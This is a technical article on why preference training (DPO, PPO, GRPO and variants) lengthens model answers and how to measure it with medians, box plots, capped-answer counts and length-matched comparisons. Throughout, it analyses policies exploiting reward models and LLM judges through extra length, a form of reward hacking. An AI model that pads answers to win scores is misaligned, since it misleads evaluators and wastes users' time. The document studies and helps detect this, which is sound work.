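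The token that ends an answer adds to the effect. *Cliff* (2026), a paper on rewarding individual reasoning steps, notes that an answer's length depends on the probability of this token at each position. A short rejected answer contains the token early, so making the whole answer less likely also makes the model less likely to stop at that point.

These mechanisms explain why training favours longer answers, but not why DPO produces answers even longer than the chosen ones. This probably happens because DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, without scoring the new answers its policy would write. The loss depends only on the gap within each pair, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls more. The lost probability must go to other answers, and nothing in the training data prevents those from being longer than either answer in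 the pair.

Park and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how the implicit reward varies with length. The reward had little or no correlation with length on answers in the preference data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on answers the trained policies generated. They conclude that DPO exploits length outside its training data, much as PPO exploits a reward model on unfamiliar answers.

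Any policy that has moved away from its reference model would show part of that result. When a policy writes its own answer, each token is on average at least as likely under the policy as under the reference model, because the average log ratio of the two probabilities is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. Longer answers add up more of these log ratios, so they tend to have a higher implicit reward whether or not training favoured length. The measured lengths are therefore better evidence of the overshoot than the 30% to 46%.

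The growth also comes early. On the dialogue data with β at 0.1, answers became almost twice as long as the reference model's within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate, judged by GPT-4, peaked at about the same point, and after that only length and KL divergence kept rising. A version of DPO with a length penalty avoided most of this early growth and improved steadily, which supports the idea that length is the easiest thing to learn first. A developer who looks only at the final model would miss this, so it makes sense to record lengths from the first few hundred steps onwards.

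### PPO and DPO on the same models

Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) compare the two methods directly in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, using each to train models of two sizes for ChatGLM, a Chinese chat service. They first balanced the reward model's training data so that, among pairs with a similar difference in length, the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one. They also used this reward model to choose the pairs for DPO.

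| Mean response length in tokens | 6B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 255.3 | 305.6 |
| After DPO | 427.5 | 410.9 |
| After PPO | 237.4 | 379.6 |

For the larger model, the paper's text gives rounded increases in answer length of 110 tokens for DPO and 75 for PPO. For the smaller model, DPO added 172 tokens, but PPO made answers 18 tokens shorter. This contradicts the paper's statement that every trained model wrote longer answers than its reference model.

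PPO scored slightly higher than DPO on a Chinese benchmark at both model sizes, with shorter answers. The 6B model's PPO answers were just over half as long as its DPO answers. Longer answers were evidently not necessary for a better score here, even with GPT-4 as the grader.

Responses still grew longer in three of the four runs that used balanced data. Balancing removes the length imbalance from the labels, but a reward model can still link length with quality in other ways, and DPO can overshoot for separate reasons.

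### Growth that comes from the loss function

The way a training algorithm averages over tokens can also lengthen answers, even if the reward does not favour longer ones. Researchers found this while studying GRPO on mathematics problems, where a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. This reward cannot favour padding directly, so the loss function's effect on length is easier to see.

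GRPO divides each answer's credit, its reward relative to the group's average, by the number of tokens in the answer. Consider two wrong answers, each with a credit of −1. One has 100 tokens and the other 400:

- In the 100-token answer, each token receives a push of −0.01.
- In the 400-token answer, each token receives a push of −0.0025.

When both answers are wrong, training discourages each token of the longer one only a quarter as strongly as each token of the shorter one, so wrong answers gradually get longer. When both are correct and receive a credit of +1, training encourages each token of the shorter one four times as strongly, so correct answers gradually get shorter.

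In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias and removed it by dividing by a constant instead. They also removed the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, and named the result Dr. GRPO. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, answers grew longer as the reward rose under both versions, but under standard GRPO they kept growing after the reward had nearly levelled off. Dr. GRPO curbed this later growth and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter, with similar accuracy.

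Other, weaker measurements are consistent with this. In *RL in Name Only*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model of the same size on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. The average length of wrong answers first fell and then rose substantially, while correct answers grew only slightly. When the researchers trained on correct answers alone, lengths stayed roughly constant. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to 100 school mathematics problems grew from 281 to 295 tokens between an early GRPO checkpoint and a later one, while correct answers stayed at 212. With so few problems, the 14-token increase could be due to chance.

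Comparing the lengths of wrong answers before and after training can also mislead. As the model improves, it solves the easier problems, so the remaining wrong answers are mostly to harder ones, which tend to need more working. Their average length can then rise even if no individual answer gets longer. Comparing models trained with GRPO and Dr. GRPO largely avoids this problem, because both improve in similar ways.

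*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the length bias in GRPO has little effect on training, because positive and negative credits roughly balance within a step. It finds a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that limits updates for whole answers instead of single tokens. GSPO discards more of the training signal, and what remains comes mostly from the better answers. Dividing by length then favours the shorter ones, so responses get shorter.

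A developer can average token losses in three ways. GRPO divides by each answer's length, so a token in a long answer counts for less. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, gives every token in the batch the same weight, as *λ-GRPO* (2025) explains. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, which also weights all tokens equally. With equal weights, the averaging itself no longer contributes to longer answers, but a link between length and reward can still lengthen them.

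The same division may affect PPO. The PPO formula does not include it, but Liu and colleagues found it in all five of the widely used open-source implementations they examined. One of these is TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used. If their version of TRL had the same fault, it may have caused some of the growth in response length in their PPO runs. It is unlikely to have caused most of that growth, because the amount differed so much between reward models.

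Dividing by response length can counteract a learned reward's bias towards longer answers. If longer answers score above the group's average, the reward pushes the policy towards length, but the division weakens the push from the longest high-scoring answers. It also weakens the push against the longest low-scoring answers. The net effect depends on how many answers score above and below the average and how their lengths vary, so removing the division may shorten or lengthen a model's answers.

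Two checks help to separate the loss function's effect on length from the reward's. The first is to rerun a short stretch of training, changing only the divisor to a constant. The second is to plot length separately for answers that score above and below their group's average on a fixed set of prompts. Growth mainly among the low-scoring answers suggests that the loss function is the cause, while growth mainly among the high-scoring ones suggests the reward.

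### Runs with current reward models

Responses have continued to grow longer even with better reward models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on Arena prompts, with the models' optional reasoning mode turned off. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which penalised verbose solutions to school mathematics problems in the edit test described earlier.

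| Model and test prompts | Tokens before | Tokens after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 1,139 | 2,374 |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | 1,171 | 2,343 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 737 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 778 | 1,670 |

Answers grew longer throughout training and at least doubled in length on both sets of prompts, even though the reward model's scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with length among answers to the same AlpacaEval instruction. This weak preference probably had such a strong effect because the KL penalty was almost absent (β = 0.001) and training ran for 400 steps, which gave a preference too weak to notice in a single comparison time to accumulate.

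Some of the added length did not improve the responses. The smaller model's Arena-Hard score, without length adjustment, rose from 66.6 to 85.8, but its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 40.1% to 33.9%. The larger model improved on both benchmarks.

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) used the same reward model in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* and found far less growth. They trained Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash with GSPO for 1,000 steps. Average response length across three benchmarks rose by about 10% for each model, from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens for Qwen and from 6,571 to 7,199 for GLM. GSPO tends to shorten responses, which may have offset part of the reward model's bias towards longer responses.

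The counting method may matter just as much. Weng and colleagues counted the model's reasoning as well as its final answer, whereas the Qwen models in Li and colleagues' experiment did not use reasoning mode. If all 415 tokens that Qwen added in Weng and colleagues' count were in the final answer, that answer could have grown by half or more while the total rose by only 11%. The published averages do not separate reasoning from the final answer.

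In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), responses grew rapidly during RLHF, but most of the growth was in the reasoning, which the reward model did not receive. The report therefore distinguishes this growth from reward hacking, the exploitation of a flaw in the reward. Longer reasoning may have led to better final answers, and the loss function may also have contributed to the growth. A reward adjustment that favoured brevity cut verbosity by 30% without loss of accuracy, so much of the growth was unnecessary. Studies of models that reason before answering need to record the lengths of the reasoning and the answer separately, because only the answer can sway a rater who doesn't see the reasoning.

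The choice of algorithm can change response length even when the models are the same. *GIFT* (2025) compares GRPO with a method that combines GRPO's groups with DPO's implicit reward. With a 7B Qwen model, the new method produced answers of 4,291 tokens, compared with 2,203 for GRPO. With a 32B model, the figures were 3,327 and 2,369. The new method's answers were longer even though it divided the learned reward by the square root of the answer's length to counter length bias. The implicit reward was still a sum over tokens, which may have reintroduced the preference for length. The new method also had a higher length-controlled win rate than GRPO at both sizes, so the longer answers were not merely padded.

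### What decides the direction

Optimisation does not always make responses longer. Length fell in the PPO run on the smaller ChatGLM model and stayed flat in some runs with checkable answers. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) found that the accuracy of two small Qwen models on test problems rose by 9 to 14 percentage points after such training, without a significant change in length. Liu and colleagues had trained one of these models with Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by length, so that division cannot have affected it.

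The covariance between length and reward accounts for much of this variety. *Cliff* derives the equivalent condition for correct-or-incorrect rewards, showing that GRPO lengthens responses if and only if the correct ones are longer than the incorrect ones. This result assumes that every token in an answer gets the same credit. It can fail because of GRPO's division by length, or because a limit on update size discards more of the signal from bad answers than from good ones.

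Within a single training run, responses can get longer on some prompts and shorter on others. When Li and colleagues trained a 7B reasoning model on mathematics with GRPO, its responses to very hard competition problems shrank from 13,213 to 11,079 tokens, while those to an easier set grew from 3,994 to 5,006. The cap on response length may explain this difference. Training cut responses off at 16,384 tokens, and a response cut off before its final answer receives no reward. On hard problems, many responses ran close to the cap, so the longest ones would have tended to fail.

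The same reasoning applies to learned rewards. A reward model for harmlessness that scores short refusals highly should shorten answers. One that penalises long-winded mathematics may shorten answers to mathematics prompts while lengthening answers to open questions. If a training run includes both kinds of prompt, the average length could stay the same even though the length for each kind changes considerably.

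A developer can estimate in advance whether optimisation will lengthen or shorten responses by running the within-prompt test of reward against length separately for each type of training prompt. Repeating the test on the policy's own answers every hundred steps or so shows whether the pressure on length is growing, fading or reversing. It also shows when answers begin to reach the token cap, after which average length can be stable even if the pressure continues.

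## Showing the change with medians and box plots

Average length can double because every answer got longer, or because a few answers kept going until they were cut off. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs the distribution of lengths before and after training. A box plot shows the main features of both distributions on one axis.

### What to count

Tokens are the natural unit for questions about training, because the loss and the KL penalty are sums over tokens. Model families use different tokenizers to split text into tokens, so token counts are comparable only if they all come from the same tokenizer. *TOUMAII* (2026), a dataset of 4.5 million preference pairs about tool use, contains answers from several model families and measures them all with the tokenizer of an unrelated model. A plot in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) compares two models counted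 with different tokenizers, so part of the gap between them may come from the counting.

Word and character counts do not depend on a tokenizer and are closer to what a rater sees. Word counts work poorly for code, tables and languages written without spaces. Characters can always be counted, but the number per token varies. English text averages roughly four characters per token. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) reports medians of 737 tokens and 1,478.5 characters for the same Korean answers, or about two characters per token.

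Which text is counted matters just as much. Park and colleagues report that preferred answers in Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogue data average 79.6 tokens, while *Preference learning in shades of gray* gives 956 characters for the same dataset. That is 12 characters per token, three times the usual figure for English. The character count probably includes the whole conversation, which each record stores along with the final answer. The gap between preferred and rejected answers, 3.9 tokens in one count and 16 characters in the other, supports this. It works out to the usual four characters per token because the shared conversation cancels out. As a percentage of length, though, the gap falls from 5% in tokens to under 2% in characters.

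Both models should answer the same prompts, with the same system prompt and sampling settings, because any of these can change response length without any training. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared three preference-training methods this way in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*. They sampled from every model with a temperature of 0.7 (how random the choice of tokens is), a top-p of 0.95 (which excludes the least likely tokens) and a cap of 256 tokens. Sampling several answers per prompt also helps, since a model's answers to the same prompt vary in length.

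A model's reasoning and its visible answers belong in separate plots, because their lengths can move in opposite directions. In *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for the speed of a basketball at the bottom of a ramp, 40 times at each reasoning setting. From the minimal setting to the high one, the median visible answer shrank from 385 characters to 184, while the median wait for the first visible token, which is mostly thinking time, rose from 0.9 seconds to 22.3.

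### Reading a box plot

Suppose a model answers ten prompts before training, with these lengths in tokens:

40, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100, 110, 130, 160, 400

The median is the middle value. With an even number of answers, it is the average of the two middle values, here 95. The lower quartile is the median of the five shortest answers, here 70, and the upper quartile is the median of the five longest, here 130. A box plot has a box between the quartiles, with a line across it at the median, so the box covers the middle half of the answers. The distance between the quartiles, here 60, is the interquartile range.

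Whiskers are lines from the box to the furthest values within 1.5 interquartile ranges of it. Here the limits are −20 and 220, so the whiskers end at 40 and 160. Any value beyond the limits, in this case the 400, is called an outlier and appears as a separate dot.

Programs differ slightly in how they compute quartiles. The Python library NumPy interpolates by default and gives 72.5 and 125 for these ten answers. The difference is negligible with hundreds of answers, but the same program should draw both boxes.

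An outlier in this sense is not an error, so a developer should not delete it. The 1.5 rule suits symmetrical data. On a bell curve, it marks about 0.7% of values as outliers, split evenly between the two ends. With the gamma-shaped lengths from the earlier example (mean 100, standard deviation 50), it marks about 2.2%, all of them long answers that are part of the model's normal output. A logarithmic axis, which *TOUMAII* uses because its lengths span several orders of magnitude, makes such data look more symmetrical. The developer then has to compute the whisker limits from the logarithms too.

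### Why the median

Suppose training has one of two outcomes. In outcome A, eight answers stay the same length and the two longest run on until the cap stops them at 1,024 tokens. In outcome B, every answer gains 60 tokens.

| | Mean | Median | Box | Whiskers | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 124 | 95 | 70 to 130 | 40 to 160 | 400 |
| Outcome A | 272.8 | 95 | 70 to 130 | 40 to 130 | 1,024 (two answers) |
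| Outcome B | 184 | 155 | 130 to 190 | 100 to 220 | 460 |

A has the higher mean length, although eight of its ten answers are exactly as long as before. The medians show that only B's answers became longer as a whole. The developer therefore needs to find out why some of A's answers never end and whether B's extra 60 tokens are useful to readers.

The ten lengths are right-skewed, as real lengths usually are. The 400-token answer raises the mean so much that seven of the ten answers are shorter than it. Without that answer, the mean would fall from 124 to 93, but the median only from 95 to 90.

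Park and colleagues' statistics for two preference datasets show how much the skew can vary. Lengths are in tokens.

| Dataset and answers | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-harmless, preferred | 79.6 | 57 | 74.0 |
| Helpful-harmless, dispreferred | 75.7 | 51 | 73.3 |
| Reddit summaries, preferred | 37.9 | 36 | 13.9 |
| Reddit summaries, dispreferred | 35.2 | 34 | 13.4 |

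In the dialogue data, the mean length of preferred answers is 40% above the median. A conventional error bar of two standard deviations around that mean would start at −68 tokens, which is impossible. Preferred answers are 5% longer by the mean but 12% longer by the median, so the choice of average also changes the apparent size of the length preference. For the summaries, the mean and median are nearly equal, so either would do.

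Neither the median nor the box changes in outcome A, so they don't show the fault at all. The upper whisker disappears and the outlier dot moves up, but the two answers at 1,024 tokens overlap as a single dot, so there seems to be only one very long answer. The mean therefore belongs next to the median. It is also the right figure for cost, because multiplying it by the number of answers gives the total number of tokens.

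### Answers that reach the cap

If an answer is cut off at the length cap, only its minimum length is known, so even one such answer makes the mean too low. The median stays correct as long as fewer than half of the answers are cut off, and the upper quartile as long as fewer than a quarter are.

Han trained a Korean model to write briefly, which lowered its median answer length to 77 tokens. Before training, 74.6% of the answers had hit the 700-token cap, so the original median was known only to be at least 700. Han then reran the original model on 150 prompts with a cap of 4,096 tokens, which no answer reached, and found a median of 737. The rerun showed that the cap had barely distorted the comparison, which could not be known from the capped answers alone.

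Rerunning with a higher cap sometimes gives very different mean lengths. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) evaluates several training runs of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model at caps of 4,096 and 16,384 tokens. For one run, the mean length equalled the cap at both settings on all five benchmarks, so every answer was cut off and the mean measured only the cap. Another run averaged between 1,378 and 2,215 tokens at both caps, so most of its answers ended before reaching the cap.

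Capped answers can also distort the box. Fleming, Lozano and colleagues (2023), in *MEDALIGN*, had language models carry out 303 instructions about patients' medical records, with answers limited to 256 tokens. Their length percentiles are the numbers needed for a simple box plot:

| Writer | Shortest | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reading the whole record in pieces | 10 | 96.5 | 177 | 256 | 256 |
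| GPT-4, reading up to 32,000 tokens | 2 | 20 | 52 | 100 | 256 |
| MPT-7B-Instruct | 1 | 11 | 23 | 231 | 298 |
| Clinicians (no cap) | 1 | 20 | 43 | 90 | 1,148 |

In the first row the upper quartile equals the maximum, so at least about a quarter of the answers stopped at the cap. A box plot would show no upper whisker and no outliers. A reader who did not know about the cap could conclude that the model never writes very long answers, when its longest answers were cut off.

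The remedy is to report the share of capped answers next to every plot. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this for two training methods, whose median answers are 5,304 and 5,017.5 tokens long. The cap is 16,384 tokens, and 14.20% of answers from the first method and 12.39% from the second are at or above it. Since both shares exceed 10%, the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles are all 16,384 for both methods, and comparing these percentiles would wrongly suggest that the methods' longest answers did not differ.

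A capped answer's measured length may not equal the cap. MPT's longest answer has 298 tokens, 42 over the limit, because Fleming and colleagues applied the cap with each model's own tokenizer but counted with GPT-4's. In *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025), a paper on generating code for hardware design, the cap of 16,384 tokens covers the prompt and the answer together, so answers to longer prompts are cut off earlier. The truncated answers therefore fall in two bars of the histogram instead of one. Most generation software records why each answer ended, and that record identifies capped answers more reliably than length does.

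Researchers disagree about what a large share of capped answers means. *GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025) plots this share over training. It is about 10% for the paper's two new methods and lower for DAPO, the existing method, and the paper takes the difference as a sign of more thorough reasoning. *ReSPO* (2026) sorts answers by length and finds that the capped ones are generally among the least accurate. Both readings may be right for their own runs, since the models and tasks differ and the two new methods did reach higher rewards than DAPO. But a capped answer is unfinished, so if the share rises, it makes sense to read some of those answers before calling them thorough.

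### Two clusters in one box

A box plot cannot show whether lengths form one group or several, but a histogram can. Suppose a model refuses 49 of 100 prompts in about 30 tokens each and answers the other 51 with essays of about 500 tokens. The box stretches from 30 to 500, although no response is near the middle of that range. The median is 500. If training makes the model refuse two more prompts, the median drops to 30. The mean is steadier here, falling only from about 270 to 260.

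The percentiles for MPT-7B-Instruct suggest something similar. Half of its answers have 23 tokens or fewer and a quarter have 231 or more, which leaves only a quarter for the wide range between. Error messages can also form a cluster. A content filter stopped at least one version of GPT-4 from answering 44 of Fleming and colleagues' 303 questions and returned a fixed error message instead. Such messages should be removed before measuring length, or they will appear in the histogram as a spike of short answers.

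Different kinds of prompts can also produce clusters. Drawing a separate pair of boxes for each kind then shows differences that a single pair would hide. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* plots the length of a reward model's written judgements before and after reinforcement learning. The judgements grew most on reasoning tasks, barely changed on chat and became slightly shorter on safety prompts.

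### Changes on individual prompts

Two box plots side by side do not show which answers changed. If training reversed the lengths in the ten-answer example, so that the prompt with the 40-token answer got a 400-token answer and vice versa, the two plots would be identical even though every answer had changed. Subtracting each prompt's answer length before training from its answer length after training, and plotting the differences, shows these changes. In the reversed example, the differences run from −360 to +360, with quartiles at −60 and +60.

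The median of these differences is the best single figure for a typical change. It can differ from the difference between the two medians. If three answers go from 10, 20 and 100 tokens to 20, 30 and 15, the median length is 20 before and after, but two of the answers grew by 10 tokens, so the median difference is +10. In the main example, the median difference is 0 for outcome A and 60 for outcome B.

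Ratios are also useful when prompts call for answers of very different lengths. The 60 added tokens in outcome B make the shortest answer 150% longer but the longest only 15% longer. The median ratio is 1.63, so the typical answer grew by 63%.

A bootstrap interval shows how much the median difference depends on which prompts happened to be in the test. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the difference for each prompt. If there are several answers per prompt, use their average length before and after training.
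2. Draw a new set of prompts at random from the original ones, equally large, allowing repeats.
3. Take the median difference in the new set.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the medians.

The bootstrap has to resample prompts, not single answers, because answers to the same prompt tend to have similar lengths. Treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow. In *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, each bootstrap draw selects questions, keeps all 16 answers to each one, and uses the same questions for every model.

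For outcome A, the interval runs from 0 to 312 tokens. In about 3% of the draws, the two runaway answers make up half or more of the sample, which is just enough to affect the upper end. Ten prompts are too few, and a real comparison needs a few hundred. Even then, the interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. According to the same paper, its intervals do not measure how results would vary with a new training run or freshly generated answers. Sampling the reference model twice and comparing the two sets of answers takes little compute and gives a check on the variation from fresh answers, since any difference in length must be due to chance.

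### Length plots in alignment papers

Papers on length in preference training often plot the whole distribution, with a dashed line at the mean, instead of using box plots. Singhal and colleagues do this for answers before and after PPO, and *RRM* (2024), which proposes a more robust way to train reward models, does it for policies trained with and without its method. Park and colleagues show the preferred, rejected and DPO-generated answers together, with one row of plots for each value of β.

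In Singhal and colleagues' plot for Stack Exchange questions, the answer lengths before and after training hardly overlap, so nearly the whole distribution must have moved, as in outcome B. The mean alone could not have shown this, because it would also have risen if a few answers had grown enormously, as in outcome A. A pair of box plots would have shown the same shift as two boxes that do not overlap.

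The plot shows only that length changed, not how much of a higher score the added length explains. To estimate that share, a developer needs the scores as well as the lengths. The developer can then either compare answers of similar length or adjust the win rate statistically for length.

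## Comparing answers of equal length

The most direct way to control for length is to compare only answers that are about equally long. This needs no fitted statistical model, but it needs enough answers of each length from both models, and these can be scarce after preference training.

### Length bands

Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers of the reference model and of the PPO policy into bands 20 tokens wide. Within each band, they subtracted the reference model's average reward from the policy's. They then averaged these differences, giving each band a weight equal to its share of all answers from both models:

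$$\text{non-length reward gain} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\big)$$

Here *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in band *b*, *N* is the total, and *r̄*<sub>b</sub> is the average reward in the band. The result estimates how much the reward would have risen if the mix of lengths had not changed.

A hypothetical example with two bands shows the calculation.

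| | Short answers | Long answers | Average reward overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% of answers, reward 0.0 | 20% of answers, reward 1.0 | 0.2 |
| After training | 20% of answers, reward 0.1 | 80% of answers, reward 1.1 | 0.9 |

The average reward rises by 0.7 overall but by only 0.1 within each length band. That 0.1 is the non-length reward gain, one-seventh of the total. The other 0.6 comes from 60% of the answers moving to a band where the reward is 1 higher.

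The weights make no difference here because both bands improve equally. If short answers instead gained 0.3 and long ones lost 0.1, the non-length gain would be 0.10 with the pooled weights, 0.22 with the mix before training, and −0.02 with the mix after training. An evaluator who reports a single figure therefore has to state the weights, and should show the bands separately if their results differ.

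Singhal and colleagues found that much of the reward gain came from the shift towards longer answers, especially on WebGPT:

| Dataset | Total reward gain, β = 0.04 | Share from within bands, β = 0.04 | Share from within bands, β = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.89 | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 27.2% | 19.1% |

They suggest the share is high on Stack Exchange because answers there had little room to get longer and because technical questions may depend more on content.

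### When the bands do not overlap

The 2% for WebGPT comes from the few length bands that held answers from both the policy and the reference model, since a band with answers from only one has no difference to average. The policy's answers were on average more than twice as long as the reference model's, so the estimate depends on the reference model's longest answers and the policy's shortest, which are not typical of either model. Stack Exchange had the same problem.

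This is why Singhal and colleagues also measured the runs with the stronger KL penalty, in which the WebGPT answers grew far less. The within-band share of the gain rose from 2.0% to 15.1%, mainly because the total gain fell from 0.82 to 0.20. The within-band gain itself was 0.02 with the weaker penalty and 0.03 with the stronger one. The stronger-penalty run supports the conclusion that little of the WebGPT gain was independent of length, although it produced a different policy.

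*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) explains that estimating how length affects win rate requires every model to produce at least some long and some short answers, a condition statisticians call positivity. One model in that paper wrote 1,883 more characters per answer than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the paper warns that the model's length-controlled win rate may therefore be inaccurate. It suggests prompting models for shorter or longer answers to fill the gaps. That would give every length band some answers from both models, but an answer prompted to be a certain length may be better or worse than one the model writes at that length without being asked.

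Changing the length bands helps only partly. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) divides its data by length into four bands that hold equal amounts of data, because fixed intervals can leave some bands nearly empty. This gives each band enough answers in total, but a band may still have too few from one of the models. The top band can also cover a wide range of lengths. If it runs from 400 to 4,000 tokens, the trained model's answers in it may still be far longer than the reference model's. Reporting each model's average length in every band shows this difference.

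### Pairs of similar length

Bands also mix answers to different prompts, so within a band one model may have answered harder questions than the other. An evaluator can avoid this by pairing the two models' answers to each prompt and keeping only the pairs of similar length.

Chacón Sartori and García (2026), in *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, used such pairs to compare an evolutionary search with a simple greedy rule for choosing source passages for a model that answers research questions. The same model wrote all the answers, with a cap of 300 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.7 judged them. The table gives the evolutionary method's win rate on 200 questions in each field.

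| Largest allowed difference in length | Computer science | Materials science |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 57.4% | 58.9% |
| 400 characters | 53.3% | 56.3% |
| 200 characters | 50.0% | 56.1% |
| 100 characters | 50.9% | 58.7% |
| 50 characters | 44.8% | 54.8% |

The advantage seems to disappear in computer science and mostly remain in materials science. But only about half of the pairs differed by 200 characters or less, and the 95% interval for the 50.0% in computer science runs from 39.8% to 60.4%. That range includes the original 57.4%, so length could explain all of the advantage there or none of it. Chacón Sartori and García set the 200-character limit before any judging. An evaluator who chose the limit afterwards could have reported either a small win or a loss in computer science.

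Matching on length can also select pairs with similar content, for example when both systems found the same passages. A judge then sees little difference between the answers, which pulls the win rate towards 50% even if one system is better. Among the quarter of matched pairs with the least overlap in wording, the evolutionary method won 62.5% in computer science and 65.4% in materials science. But these groups had only 24 and 26 pairs, and the computer science figure fell to 45.8% with a different measure of similarity.

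Comparing only answers of similar length discards the most data after training that greatly lengthens answers, which is when controlling for length matters most. The standard error of the win rate is about 7 percentage points with 50 pairs of similar length and about 20 with 6 pairs.

If many models have answered the same questions, an evaluator can compare answers of similar length without discarding questions. For each of 300 questions about research papers, *RPC-Bench* (2026) takes the three model answers closest in length and asks people to compare them. This works well for its purpose there, which is to check whether a judge model agrees with people. The method is less suited to comparing a trained model with its reference model, because it would rarely select both if one writes much longer answers.

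### Training for length alone

Instead of removing length from the comparison, a developer can change only length and measure how much of the improvement this reproduces. Singhal and colleagues did so by replacing the learned reward in PPO with

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

where *L* is a target length. An answer of exactly *L* tokens earns 1, and one of half that length earns 0.5. The reward contains no information about content. The targets were 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack Exchange and 120 on RLCD.

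They also tested a baseline without training, which picks the longest of eight answers from the reference model. The table shows how often simulated raters preferred each method's answers to the reference model's ordinary answers, with mean lengths in tokens in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
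| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets. Each win rate comes from 500 prompts and has a standard error of about 2 points, so differences of 1 or 2 points may be due to chance. RLCD and Stack Exchange are the cleanest comparisons because the two policies' answers were nearly equal in length. On WebGPT, the policy trained with the learned reward wrote answers almost twice as long, but its win rate was only 2 points higher.

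The longest-of-eight results show that the raters did not simply reward length. On WebGPT and RLCD, these answers were longer than those from the length-only policy but won far less often. Training on a length reward must therefore have changed something besides length.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty caused the difference. Repetitive or broken text is unlikely under the reference model, so the penalty discourages the policy from using it to reach its target and may push the policy towards more descriptive answers. The runs without the penalty fit this explanation, since their answers were much longer on WebGPT and RLCD but won only 53% and 51% of comparisons. Selection may also have hurt the longest-of-eight answers, because the longest of several random samples is often one that went off topic.

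A length-only policy shows what the whole training procedure achieves without preference data, so it does not isolate the effect of length. If the policy trained on the learned reward does not beat it, the preference data added nothing that the raters could detect. Comparing the two policies' answers with each other would be a more sensitive test than comparing each with the reference model's.

The win rates also don't match the length-band results. Stack Exchange had the largest share of reward gain within length bands, 53%, but even choosing the longest of eight answers won 57% of comparisons there, about as many as PPO won. Within-band gain is measured in the reward model's own scores, and another grader may not prefer an answer that scores higher at the same length.

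Taking the longest of eight answers requires generating eight answers per prompt. A length-only run takes as much compute as any other PPO run, in this case about 16 hours on two graphics processors, but it requires no reward model. The developer also has to choose the target length so that the final lengths match those of the policy under test, and on WebGPT they did not match.

In a related experiment, *ToolRL* (2025) trains models to use software tools and adds a reward for longer reasoning to the rewards for correct format and correct results. The reasoning grew longer, but accuracy did not consistently improve, and smaller models sometimes got worse. Unlike a judge's preference, an accuracy score can't be raised by making an answer look impressive.

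### Reference answers of similar length

An evaluator can also match the lengths of answers before judging them. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark called AdapAlpaca, for which a version of GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, each within a different length range. The benchmark compares a tested answer with the reference from the same range.

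The reference answers also serve as a length-only baseline. GPT-4 wrote both these answers and AlpacaEval's usual reference answers, which average 364 words. When the judge compared the two sets, changing only the requested length moved the new answers' win rate from 21% to 71%.

| Requested words | Average words written | Win rate against the usual reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% |
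| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% |

To explain this pattern, Hu and colleagues split the quality a judge perceives into two parts. "Desirability" is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It depends on factors such as correctness, consistency and tone, but not on length. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure as conditional entropy. It tends to grow with length, but repeating the same text does not increase it.

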